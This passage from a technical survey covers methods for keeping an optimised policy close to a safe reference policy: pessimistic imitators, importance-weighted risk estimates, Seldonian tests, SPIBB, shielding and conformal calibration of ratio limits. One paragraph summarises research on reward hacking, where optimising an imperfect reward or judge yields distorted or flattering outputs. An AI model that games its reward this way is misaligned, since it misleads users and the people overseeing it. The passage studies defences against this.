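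As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2022. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. When the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the set contains the true model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A large enough set contains the true model with high probability. A policy that stays close to the imitator is then at least as close to the demonstrator. The same holds for a ratio cap, since $c$ times the imitator's probability is at most $c$ times the demonstrator's.

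The agent asks for help less and less often, and the sum over time of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite. But nobody knew how to compute such an imitator for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They thought a group of separately trained models might be a step toward this, but were reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss the one model that matters.

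*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives a practical procedure for a group of $k$ models. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average over all $k$. With $s = 1$, the numerator is the lowest probability, as in the pessimistic imitator, so any model can block an output by giving it zero probability. With $s = 2$, if three models give an output probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the procedure accepts it 60% of the time. If it has accepted nothing after $R$ rounds, it abstains. The user has to believe that at least $s$ of the models are safe, and models with similar training may share the same fault.

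A KL limit matters most when the reward is wrong, so other recent work studies the reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold beyond which optimising an imperfect reward distorts the output without further increasing the true reward. It recommends hedging between the imperfect reward and closeness to the reference. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) examines automatic judges that are right about typical outputs but overrate a few rare ones. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery of users, correcting the judge with expert labels on typical outputs did not fix the problem, because the overrated outputs hardly ever appeared in the labelled set. Envelope sampling, a different way of choosing which outputs the experts label, reduced the problem.

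*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) challenges the need for a KL limit. Policies trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but policies trained on a reward model designed to be pessimistic did better without the penalty, even though they moved far from the reference policy. This suggests that moving far from the reference isn't harmful in itself and that caution can be built into the reward instead. But this approach relies on the reward model being pessimistic about every action an optimiser might find, while a ratio cap works whatever the reward is.

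### When the reference policy breaks the constraint

All of these limits depend on the reference policy being safe. If the reference policy makes false claims in 8% of answers and the tolerance is 5%, a ratio cap can only guarantee that the new policy's rate is at most some multiple of 8%, and even an exact copy of the reference policy would exceed the tolerance.

Sometimes the designers can repair the reference policy first. If the medical model can decline to answer, and declining counts as harmless, declining a random 37.5% of questions lowers the risk from 8% to 5%. That is exactly the limit, so the ratio bound alone would not let the new policy differ from the repaired one. Declining more often, or declining mainly the questions the model most often gets wrong, would create some slack.

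Alternatively, the agent can use the flawed baseline policy only as guidance. Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues did this in 2020 with an algorithm for robots and similar control tasks. Each round first updates the agent's policy to increase reward, then moves it towards the baseline, and finally moves it to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraints. The agent can thus learn from a baseline that performs the task well but violates the constraints. The last step relies on the agent's estimates of which policies satisfy the constraints, so the agent can still violate them while those estimates are poor.

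## Judging a new policy from the safe policy's records

The ratio bound covers the case where all the harm comes from the actions a new policy takes more often than the reference policy. The reference policy's records show which actions caused harm. Before deploying the new policy, developers can estimate its risk by reweighting these records, a technique called importance weighting.

To derive the weights, write the new policy's risk as a sum over actions, then multiply and divide by the reference policy's probability of each action:

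$$\mathbb{E}_X\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid X)\,\ell(X,a)=\mathbb{E}_X\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid X)\,\frac{\pi_t(a\mid X)}{\pi_0(a\mid X)}\,\ell(X,a).$$

The right-hand side is an average over what the reference policy does, with each loss multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With $n$ records, the estimate is

$$\hat R(\pi_t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_t(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)},$$

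where $w_i$ is the importance weight of record $i$. In the three-action example from the previous section, 1,000 records contain on average 9 violations from action a, 1.6 from b and 10 from c. The weights are 0.11, 6.25 and 20, so these count as 1, 10 and 200 violations. The estimated risk is 211 in 1,000, or 21.1%, which is the optimised policy's true risk.

### What the estimate requires

The reference policy must have some probability of taking every action that the new policy may take. If it had never taken action c, the records would not show c's harm, and the estimated risk would be 1.1%. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, note that missing actions lead importance weighting to underestimate a policy's average return. Underestimating rewards is cautious, but underestimating losses makes a dangerous policy look safe. Developers can reverse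 the error by estimating the average of $B-\ell$ and subtracting the result from $B$. Any action missing from the records then counts as if it always caused the maximum loss, and the estimate in the example rises to 41.1%.

Developers also need to know how likely the safe policy was to choose each action. When these probabilities have to be estimated, as with human decisions, small errors matter if the probabilities are small. If a doctor chooses a treatment 2% of the time and the estimate is 1%, the weight doubles. The records must also include whatever influenced the choice. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked very ill but didn't record this, reweighting can't separate the effect of the drug from that of the illness.

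Finally, the contexts must come from the same source as before, and actions must have the same consequences. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the world changes, and mention that companies often retrain their advertising policies daily for this reason.

### How much the records are worth

Even when all these conditions hold, a few heavily weighted records can dominate the estimate. The effective sample size,

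$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

is roughly the number of direct observations of the new policy that would be equally informative. For the optimised policy in the three-action example, 1,000 records are worth about 90.

This formula uses only the weights, so it can overstate the precision of the estimate. In the example, about ten harmful instances of action c account for 95% of the estimated risk. If the records happened to contain six instead of ten, the estimate would fall from 21.1% to 13.1%. The standard error is 6.3 percentage points, the same as for about 41 direct observations.

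Long sequences make the problem much worse because the ratios multiply over the steps. If a new language model makes each of an answer's 200 tokens 1.05 times as likely as the old one did, the answer's weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000.

That case is extreme, because most answers have some ratios above 1 and some below. Suppose the old model chooses evenly between two words at every step, and the new one chooses one of them 52.5% of the time. Then 1,000 recorded answers of 200 tokens are worth about as much as 600 answers from the new model. If the new model chooses that word 60% of the time, they are worth less than one. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) cites a proof that the data needed by methods based on importance weighting grows exponentially with the length of the task.

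### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

Developers usually have several candidates. They may, for example, have saved twenty versions of a model during training. If they estimate the risk of each and deploy the most aggressively optimised one that looks safe, the choice favours candidates whose risk the data happen to understate, as Prinster and colleagues point out. This selection bias is also known as the optimiser's curse.

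Suppose the tolerance is 10% and a candidate's true risk is 12%. In a test on 100 of its own actions, the candidate passes if at most 10 break the constraint, which happens about one time in three. If the developers test twenty such candidates independently, the chance that none passes is only about 0.03%, so they will almost surely find one that passes, although all twenty are unsafe. The lowest of the twenty risk estimates will typically be around 6%, half the true risk.

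When all the candidates are tested on the same records, their errors tend to go in the same direction, so a false pass is less likely than with independent tests. But the bias remains, and is larger for reweighted records because their estimates are noisier.

### Testing one candidate on fresh records

Thomas and colleagues avoid selection bias by testing a single candidate on records that played no part in choosing it. The user specifies the lowest acceptable average return and an error probability $\delta$. The algorithm puts a fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set. It uses the training set to find the candidate with the highest predicted return among those likely to pass the test, then uses the test set to compute a lower bound on that candidate's return. If the bound meets the user's minimum, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise it outputs "No Solution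 Found", and the old policy stays in service. Prinster and colleagues address selection bias with conformal calibration instead.

The same procedure works for risk, with an upper bound instead of a lower one. The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded values is likely to be from its expectation. If no weight exceeds $W$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

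$$R(\pi)\le \hat R(\pi)+W B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For 1,000 plain, unweighted losses between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039. The margin grows in proportion to the largest weight, as the policies from the three-action example show:

| Policy | Largest weight | What 1,000 records are worth | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 1 | 1,000 | 0.039 |
| $\beta=0.6$ | 3.75 | 543 | 0.15 |
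| $\beta=1$ | 5 | 360 | 0.19 |
| $\beta=3$ | 7.5 | 176 | 0.29 |
| $\pi_t$ | 20 | 90 | 0.77 |

Even with the margin of 0.039, a policy meets a 5% tolerance only if its estimated risk is at most 1.1%, so the medical model now in service, with a risk of 2%, would almost always fail. For unweighted losses that are either 0 or 1, an exact binomial calculation gives a much tighter bound: 20 violations in 1,000 answers give an upper bound of about 2.9%. But this calculation doesn't apply to weighted losses. When weights reach 7.5, the Hoeffding margin is 0.29, so no policy can pass, even if the records contain no violations. Reducing that margin to 0.03 would take about 94,000 records.

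Thomas and colleagues use a tighter bound from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh's *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), which depends on how much the weighted values vary as well as how large they can be. For the limited policy with $\beta=3$, a bound of this form has a margin of about 0.13. The method also caps very large weighted returns. Returns in their set-up are never negative, so capping can only lower the average, and the lower bound remains valid. Capping large losses would understate harm, so a user who wants to bound risk this way should again work with $B-\ell$.

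They also tried two approximate methods that need less data: Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the records. In simulations with skewed data and a permitted error rate of 5%, the concentration bound produced no errors. The t-test's error rate approached 5% as the samples grew, and the bootstrap's was close to 5% at every sample size. The approximate methods have no strict guarantee, and their error rates can exceed 5% for some kinds of data.

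In the Mountain Car game, the algorithm with the strict bound found a safe improvement after 900 recorded episodes. A variant needed only 400. To avoid overfitting a small training set, it searches only among mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. In a half-and-half mixture, for example, an action with a probability of 0.4 under the initial policy must end up between 0.2 and 0.7. The bootstrap version, run repeatedly as data came in, could guarantee improvements with as few as 50 episodes. Across all versions, fewer than 0.6% of policies were wrongly declared safe in Mountain Car, and none were in a small gridworld or an advertising task based on data from a large company.

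Each run of the algorithm adds to the chance of error. The original paper stated that the probability of accepting at least one bad policy over $k$ rounds is at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 5\%$, the bound reaches 100% at 20 rounds, so a user who plans many updates has to set a much smaller $\delta$ for each.

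Tests of this kind also favour small changes. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, observe that the estimates are most precise for candidates similar to the policy that produced the records. Near-copies of that policy therefore have the best chance of passing, and the records from their deployment are again most useful for judging near-copies. They propose deploying several different policies that have already passed the test and collecting an equal share of the data from each, which makes the precision more even across candidates. This helps only if there are several safe policies that behave differently.

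### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the approach to constraints of the user's choosing. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(\pi_D)\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where $\pi_D$ is the solution the algorithm returns when given data $D$, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour. Setting $g$ to a policy's risk minus the tolerance $\alpha$ gives the constraint used here. The user only has to be able to recognise bad outcomes, and the algorithm's designer has to make sure the guarantee holds. Algorithms that rely on a convenient but not strictly true assumption, such as normally distributed averages, are called quasi-Seldonian.

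The main demonstration of the method for sequential decisions used a simulator of human metabolism. The policy calculated how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal, and the constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common than under the initial policy. A standard algorithm that only penalised low blood sugar often proposed policies that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. The researchers presented this as a proof of principle, not as a treatment ready for patients. They noted that the framework can't prevent harm the user didn't think to specify.

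A 95% guarantee covers all runs of the algorithm, including those that return no policy, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the returned policies are safe. If every candidate is unsafe, up to 5% of runs may still return one, and all of the returned policies will be unsafe. How much trust a returned policy deserves therefore depends partly on how good the candidates were.

### Copying the reference where the records are thin

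The methods so far accept or reject a whole policy. Laroche and colleagues' method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), decides separately for each action in each state, based on how often the records contain that action in that state. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy must take the action with the same probability as the reference policy. The new policy gives the remaining probability in each state to the action that looks best among those that meet the threshold.

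Suppose the reference policy takes three actions in some state with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the records contain 60, 30 and 4 examples of them. With a threshold of 10 examples, the new policy keeps the third action at 0.1 and gives the other 0.9 to the better of the first two. If no action reaches the threshold, the new policy copies the reference policy in that state.

SPIBB estimates the environment's transition probabilities and rewards from the records, so it doesn't have to multiply likelihood ratios over a whole episode. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's expected return is at most $\zeta$ below the reference policy's. The permitted shortfall $\zeta$ shrinks as the threshold rises. The proof builds on an earlier result that requires every action in every state to appear at least

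$$N_\wedge=\frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}$$

times, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. SPIBB drops the requirement that every action reach the threshold, but the threshold itself still has to be enormous. For a grid of 25 states with four actions, a largest return of 1, a discount factor of 0.95, $\zeta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives more than eight million. In practice, researchers use thresholds of about 3 to 20, at which the theorem permits a shortfall larger than the largest possible return. The evidence for SPIBB at these settings is therefore experimental.

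The evidence for SPIBB is fairly good. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random data sets for each set-up and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies. In a 25-state grid, ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes produced disastrous policies even from large data sets. The reference policy took some actions so rarely that the records contained only one or two examples, and a lucky outcome could make such an action look excellent. SPIBB avoided this mistake in nearly all settings.

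In randomly generated environments with a very good reference policy, only the SPIBB algorithms passed the safety test on the worst 1% of runs. With a poor reference policy, which is easy to improve on, ordinary reinforcement learning did better than SPIBB on small data sets. In a simulated helicopter task, a version of SPIBB for neural networks improved on the reference policy on average, while the standard algorithm produced a policy significantly worse than the reference.

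One variant lets the new policy take a rarely recorded action less often than the reference policy did, but never more often. It has no proof of safety, but it was usually safer in the experiments because it could drop actions that looked bad.

Later work has tried to make SPIBB less rigid and less demanding. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual one and improved both safety and average performance in their tests. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes how to use binary search to compute the threshold for a chosen $\zeta$ and $\delta$. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, extended the theory to agents that build their own model of the world and keep learning while they act. Their algorithm matched or beat strong competitors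 on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. But like a trust-region method, it limits only the size of each update, not the total departure from the original policy.

A more basic limitation of SPIBB is that it protects only the average return. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that it assumes the reference policy is safe and offers no guarantee about safety itself. They add a shield, which filters out dangerous actions. The algorithm uses the records to compute a range for each transition probability, and then the worst-case probability of entering an unsafe state after each action. It forbids actions for which this probability exceeds a set limit. The designers must list the unsafe states and the possible transitions.

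In four test environments, the shielded versions generally did better when data were scarce. In the largest, a Pacman maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run. But the shield doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken. With a limit of 20%, the value used in three of the four environments, an agent could in principle take a 20% risk five times and have a 67% chance of disaster. A user who wants to limit the risk over a whole episode would need a much lower limit at each step.

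In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data*, Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to children on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. They had more than 6,000 hours of records from 78 patients. Because no two patients are in exactly the same state, the researchers grouped similar states into 100 clusters and counted the clinicians' actions in each.

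| Policy | Disagreement with clinicians | Estimated value (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of clinicians | 6% | −4.32 |
| SPIBB-style, threshold 5 | 20% | −3.04 |
| Unconstrained learning | 68% | −0.18 |

The unconstrained policy has the highest estimated value, but it also departs furthest from the data, where such estimates are least reliable. A policy can disagree with clinicians because it is better or worse than they are, so disagreement doesn't measure harm. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues say that neither estimated value nor disagreement establishes clinical safety, and they call for validation at other hospitals and direct review by clinicians before any use on patients.

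### Approving, rejecting or abstaining

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, instead decide whether to deploy a candidate policy by testing it in a simulator and comparing it with other policies whose safety they have already measured. Their system gives one of three answers: deploy, do not deploy, or abstain. If it abstains, a conventional industrial controller runs the process.

The system first simulates the candidate under stresses such as sensor noise and delayed controls. It concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, especially those likely to occur in operation. A small neural network uses the results to predict the probability that the candidate is unsafe, meaning that it fails in more than 5% of the operating scenarios. The system then adds a margin, which it computes with a conformal method from the network's errors on 500 calibration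 policies. It approves the candidate if the prediction plus the margin is at most 0.05, rejects it if the prediction alone is above 0.05, and abstains otherwise.

Jang and colleagues tested the system on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. In the main comparison, an average of 4.4% of the policies it approved were unsafe, against 8.6% for the best baseline. It gave a definite answer in 88.6% of cases. A second comparison included a stronger baseline and adjusted every method to answer in 85% of cases. The system's unsafe rate was then 4.8%, against 7.2% for the best baseline, so it was a third lower rather than about half. The guarantee applies only to the simulated process.

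The formal guarantee is weaker than the measured results. It limits the probability that a candidate is both unsafe and approved to at most 10%. If fewer than 10% of candidates are unsafe, a system that approves everything meets this limit. With so few unsafe candidates, the margin is zero because the method assigns no error to safe calibration policies, and the decision depends entirely on the neural network. If the system approves only a fifth of candidates, half of the approved ones can be unsafe without violating the guarantee.

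The guarantee also assumes that the candidate is exchangeable with the calibration policies, meaning it could just as well have been one of them. Jang and colleagues trained the calibration policies from 18 configurations with 28 random seeds each. A new policy from a randomly chosen configuration and seed would fit the assumption reasonably well, but a policy with a new architecture would not, nor would one the developers picked because it performed best. Jang and colleagues list selection bias as one violation of the assumption.

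To see the effect of selection, suppose that 4% of training runs produce a policy that is unsafe but wins approval, and that these policies earn the highest rewards by taking shortcuts. Submitting the policy from a randomly chosen run then carries a 4% chance of an unsafe deployment, but if developers train 20 policies and submit the one with the highest reward, the chance rises to 56%. They could restore exchangeability by also choosing each calibration policy as the highest-reward policy from 20 runs, but 500 calibration policies would then require 10,000 training runs.

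Changes in operating conditions also weaken the protection. When conditions differed by 10% from those assumed, the share of approved policies that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At 30% it rose to 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%. Abstaining also carries risk. The fallback is a robust version of a standard controller, with its constraints tightened by 15%. Without the extra tightening, that controller had a failure rate of 11.2% in the same tests, so the fallback's safety needs checking as carefully as the candidate's.

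## Setting the limit by conformal calibration

The tests in the previous section accept or reject a finished policy. Conformal policy control instead uses the safe policy's records to choose the ratio limit $\beta$. If the optimised policy is too risky, the method scales it back towards the reference policy. The calculation extends *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which chooses one setting of a program so that its expected loss stays within a tolerance.

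### Conformal risk control

Suppose a program lists possible diagnoses for a patient, and the loss is the share of the patient's actual illnesses that the list leaves out. Increasing a setting $\theta$ makes the list longer. Longer lists leave out fewer illnesses but are less useful, so the hospital wants the smallest $\theta$ that keeps the expected loss at or below $\alpha$.

The hospital has $n$ past cases with known illnesses, and $L_i(\theta)$ is the loss in case $i$. It adds one imaginary case with the maximum loss $B$ and chooses the smallest $\theta$ that satisfies

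$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\theta)+B\right)\le\alpha .$$

With 99 cases, a maximum loss of 1 and a tolerance of 5%, the 99 losses may add up to at most 4.

We can see why this works by imagining that the hospital already knew the next patient's illnesses and chose $\theta$ so that the average loss over all $n+1$ cases was at most $\alpha$. If the cases are exchangeable, the next patient is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so that patient's expected loss equals this average. The real hospital doesn't know the next patient's loss and assumes the worst, so it chooses a list that is at least as long. A longer list never leaves out more illnesses, so the expected loss is still at most $\alpha$.

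With 1,000 cases, the imaginary case raises the average by at most 0.1 percentage points, while the Hoeffding margin for 1,000 unweighted records was 3.9 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent cases and under a mild continuity condition, the expected loss is at most $2B/(n+1)$ below the tolerance. They tested the method on a program that marks polyps in images of the gut, with 1,000 calibration images and a tolerance of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed 9.87% of polyp pixels on average.

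### When more caution can raise the loss

Many losses can sometimes rise as a program becomes more cautious. For example, a filter might remove doubtful claims from a medical answer, where the loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false. If four claims remain and one is false, the loss is 25%. A stricter filter that also removes one of the true claims raises the loss to 33%.

The last step of the proof then fails, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, analyse the example in detail. A program has one perfectly safe setting and $m$ unsafe ones. Each unsafe setting fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the rule picks the least cautious setting that looks safe on the records. If $q$ is the chance that an unsafe setting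 looks safe, the expected loss is

$$p\,\big(1-(1-q)^m\big).$$

If the tolerance is 10% and an unsafe setting fails 20% of the time, a test on 100 records will make it look safe 0.23% of the time. With 1,000 such settings, at least one looks safe 90% of the time, and the expected loss is 18%. Developers who test many candidate policies face the same selection bias.

Prinster and colleagues reverse the search. They start from the safest setting, move towards less cautious ones, and stop before the first that fails the check. The chosen setting and every more cautious one must therefore pass. In the example, the search gets past the safe setting only if the next one happens to look safe, so the expected loss falls from 18% to about 0.05%.

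Angelopoulos and colleagues had already described an equivalent rule in an appendix, but proved only that it works in the limit of infinitely many records. For finite samples they offered a stricter rule, which replaces each record's loss at a setting with its largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This rule is valid but can be stricter than necessary. Suppose one record has losses of 1 and 0 at two neighbouring settings and another has 0 and 1. The average loss is 0.5 at both settings, but the replacement raises it to 1 at the less cautious one.

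Reversing the search is not enough for a guarantee. Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with three records, shown here for a tolerance of 0.10 and a maximum loss of 0.15:

| | Least cautious | Second | Third | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| Record 2 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Record 3 | 0.075 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

Two of the three records are for calibration and the other is the new case. With the imaginary loss of 0.15 added, a setting passes if the two calibration losses sum to at most 0.15. If record 1 is the new case, all four settings pass and the search ends at the least cautious, where record 1 has a loss of 0.15. The search ends at the second setting if record 2 is the new case, and at the third if record 3 is. The new case has the maximum loss every time, so the expected loss is 0.15 instead of 0.10.

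The method fails here because the chosen setting depends so heavily on which record is missing. Prinster and colleagues prove that, when this dependence is weak, the reversed search satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\theta)\big]\le\alpha+K\varepsilon .$$

Here $K$ is the most that any record's loss can change per unit of $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the average change in the chosen setting $\hat\theta$ when one record replaces another. If the loss changes by at most 2 per unit and replacing a record moves the setting by 0.001 on average, the expected loss is at most 0.002 above the tolerance. A user who knows $K$ can work out how far one record could move the setting, then lower the target enough to bring the bound back to $\alpha$.

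The condition on $K$ is restrictive. The share of false claims jumps whenever a claim crosses the filter's threshold, so no finite $K$ exists for that loss. Even for a smooth loss, $K$ depends on the environment, which the user may not know.

### Two other bounds for such losses

At about the same time, Angelopoulos (2026) proved a related result in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*. For each record, he compares the setting the algorithm would choose without that record with the setting a reference algorithm would choose with it. Let $s$ be the average amount by which the loss on the record is higher under the first setting than under the second. If the reference algorithm keeps the expected loss within $\alpha-s$, the real algorithm keeps it within $\alpha$. When more caution never raises the loss, $s$ is zero and the result reduces to the original guarantee.

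Angelopoulos estimates $s$ by resampling the calibration records. The estimate was 0.006 for an image classifier that may decline to answer, using 1,000 records, and 0.00007 for the share of wrongly marked pixels in the polyp task, using 500 records. These corrections are so small that the original method would have been nearly safe without them. But he does not prove that the resampling estimate is reliable, and leaves this to future work.

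Neither result is a special case of the other. Prinster and colleagues' search is always at least as cautious as Angelopoulos's rule for a single setting, and their stability condition is generally easier to satisfy. Angelopoulos's main theorem does not need smooth losses and covers programs with several settings at once.

Aldirawi and colleagues avoid stability assumptions altogether. If the user chooses among $m$ settings, the records are independent and the safest setting has an expected loss within $\alpha$, the original rule exceeds the tolerance by at most

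$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}} .$$

For 100 settings and a maximum loss of 1, this is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 records and 1.8 points with 10,000. Doubling the number of settings adds only about 0.4 points at 1,000 records. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the original rule's excess can be of this order. A user can subtract the excess from the target in advance if the safest setting meets the lower target.

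With reweighted records, the excess grows in proportion to the largest weight. In the three-action example, the limited policy at $\beta=3$ has a largest weight of 7.5, so the bound for 100 candidate limits and 1,000 records is 42 points. This is no more useful than the Hoeffding margin of 29 points for a single candidate.

### Moving the setting from the loss to the policy

All of these results concern a setting that changes the loss of each record, but many constraints have no such setting. For example, whether a laboratory can make a given protein depends on the protein, not on a threshold in the program. Prinster and colleagues therefore use a setting, the ratio limit $\beta$, that changes how often the policy takes each action and leaves the loss unchanged. Larger values of $\beta$ make the policy less cautious.

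The records come from the reference policy $\pi_0$, but the next action will come from the limited policy $\pi_t^{(\beta)}$, so the two are no longer exchangeable. Importance weights correct for this. In the first round of deployment, the weight of record $i$ is

$$w_i(\beta)=\frac{\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)} .$$

The imaginary worst-case record needs a weight too. Angelopoulos and colleagues had a weighted method for cases where the contexts change, and there the user can see the new context and compute its weight before choosing the setting. A policy's limit has to be in place before the policy draws an action, so nobody knows the new action's weight. Prinster and colleagues use the largest weight that any action could have, $w_{\max}(\beta)$, and require

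$$\frac{\sum_i w_i(\beta)\,\ell_i+w_{\max}(\beta)\,B}{\sum_i w_i(\beta)+w_{\max}(\beta)}\le\alpha .$$

If all the weights are 1, this is the condition for conformal risk control. The full algorithm for the first round works as follows:

1. Split the reference policy's records. Use one part to train the optimised policy $\pi_t$ and keep the other for calibration.
2. Draw a set of candidate actions from $\pi_t$ without carrying any of them out. Compute the likelihood ratio $\pi_t/\pi_0$ for every candidate and every calibration record.
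3. Arrange possible limits in increasing order, based on the observed ratios. Start with a limit $\beta_{\min}$ so low that the limited policy equals $\pi_0$.
4. At each limit, estimate the normaliser $\psi$ as the average of $\min(1,\ \beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$ over the candidates. Each record's weight is its ratio or $\beta$, whichever is smaller, divided by $\psi$. The largest weight among the candidates serves as $w_{\max}$.
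5. If the condition holds, go on to the next limit. If it fails, stop and return the last limit that passed. If even $\beta_{\min}$ fails, keep $\pi_0$.

The search needs only the losses that the reference policy has already incurred. Testing a limit doesn't require training or deploying a policy, so a user can change the tolerance and immediately repeat the calculation.

### The three-action example, calibrated

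In the example from the section on limiting departure, the reference policy has a risk of 2.1% and the optimised policy has a risk of 21.1%. Suppose the user accepts a risk of 10%. In an average set of 1,000 records, 9 violations come from action a, 1.6 from b and 10 from c.

At $\beta=3$, each record of action a has weight 0.28, and each record of b or c has weight 7.5. The weighted losses add up to $9\times0.28+11.6\times7.5=89.5$. The worst-case record adds 7.5 to both this sum and the total weight of 1,000, so the estimate is $97/1{,}007.5=9.6\%$, and the search continues. With an average set of 100 records, the same limit gives an estimate of $16.45/107.5=15.3\%$ and fails.

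For limits between 0.11 and 6.25, the condition for an average set of $n$ records simplifies to

$$\beta\le\frac{0.09}{0.016+9/n} .$$

The term $9/n$ comes from the worst-case record. It dominates when there are 100 records and hardly matters when there are 10,000:

| Records | Calibrated limit $\beta$ | Largest ratio to $\pi_0$ | True risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | keep $\pi_0$ | 1 | 2.1% | 1.12 |
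| 100 | 0.85 | 4.6 | 5.9% | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 7.8 | 9.3% | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 9.9% | 2.01 |
| Perfect knowledge | 5.6 | 8.5 | 10.0% | 2.02 |

With 10 records, even the reference policy fails the check. The worst-case record is one of eleven records in the estimate and adds 9 percentage points by itself, bringing the estimate to $1.21/11=11\%$. The agent then has to keep $\pi_0$.

A user who knew the reference policy's risk exactly could apply the ratio bound without calibration. The largest ratio it allows is $0.10/0.021=4.8$, which corresponds to a limit of 0.91 and a reward of 1.57. Calibrating on an average set of 100 records gives about the same result, and using 1,000 records gives a much better one. The records show that most actions that gain probability are harmless instances of b, whereas the ratio bound must hold even if all the added probability goes to harmful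 actions.

### The guarantee and its stability term

Prinster and colleagues prove that the calibrated policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]\le\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon .$$

The expectation covers the calibration records, the new context and the policy's random choice of action. As before, $\varepsilon$ measures how much the result depends on single records, but now in relative terms. Let $\hat\beta$ and $\hat\beta'$ be the limits that the search returns for two calibration sets that differ in one record. Then $\varepsilon$ is a bound on the expected value of

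$$\frac{|\hat\beta-\hat\beta'|}{\min(\hat\beta,\hat\beta')} .$$

With a tolerance of 10% and a maximum loss of 1, the expected loss is at most 10.9% if exchanging one record changes the limit by 1% on average.

Like the original proof, this one starts from an imaginary user who already knows the new record. This user's limit $\beta^*$ keeps the weighted average loss within $\alpha$, and so does every smaller limit, because the search requires all smaller limits to pass. The real search assigns the unknown record the maximum loss and the largest weight, so its limit is never above $\beta^*$. The proof needs the stability term only because the real limit varies with which record is the new one, and the term accounts for that variation. The factor $\max(\alpha, B-\alpha)$ is the greatest possible distance between a single loss and the tolerance $\alpha$.

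This step requires that a small change in the limit cause only a small change in the policy, which capping the ratio guarantees. If the limit rises by 20%, the capped value $\min(\pi_t,\beta\pi_0)$ of each action rises by between 0 and 20%, and so does the sum of these values, the normaliser $\psi$. The probability of an action is its capped value divided by $\psi$, so it can rise or fall by a factor of at most 1.2. In the example, raising the limit from 3 to 3.6 lowers the probability of action a from 0.25 to 0.22 and raises that of action c from 0.150 to 0.157.

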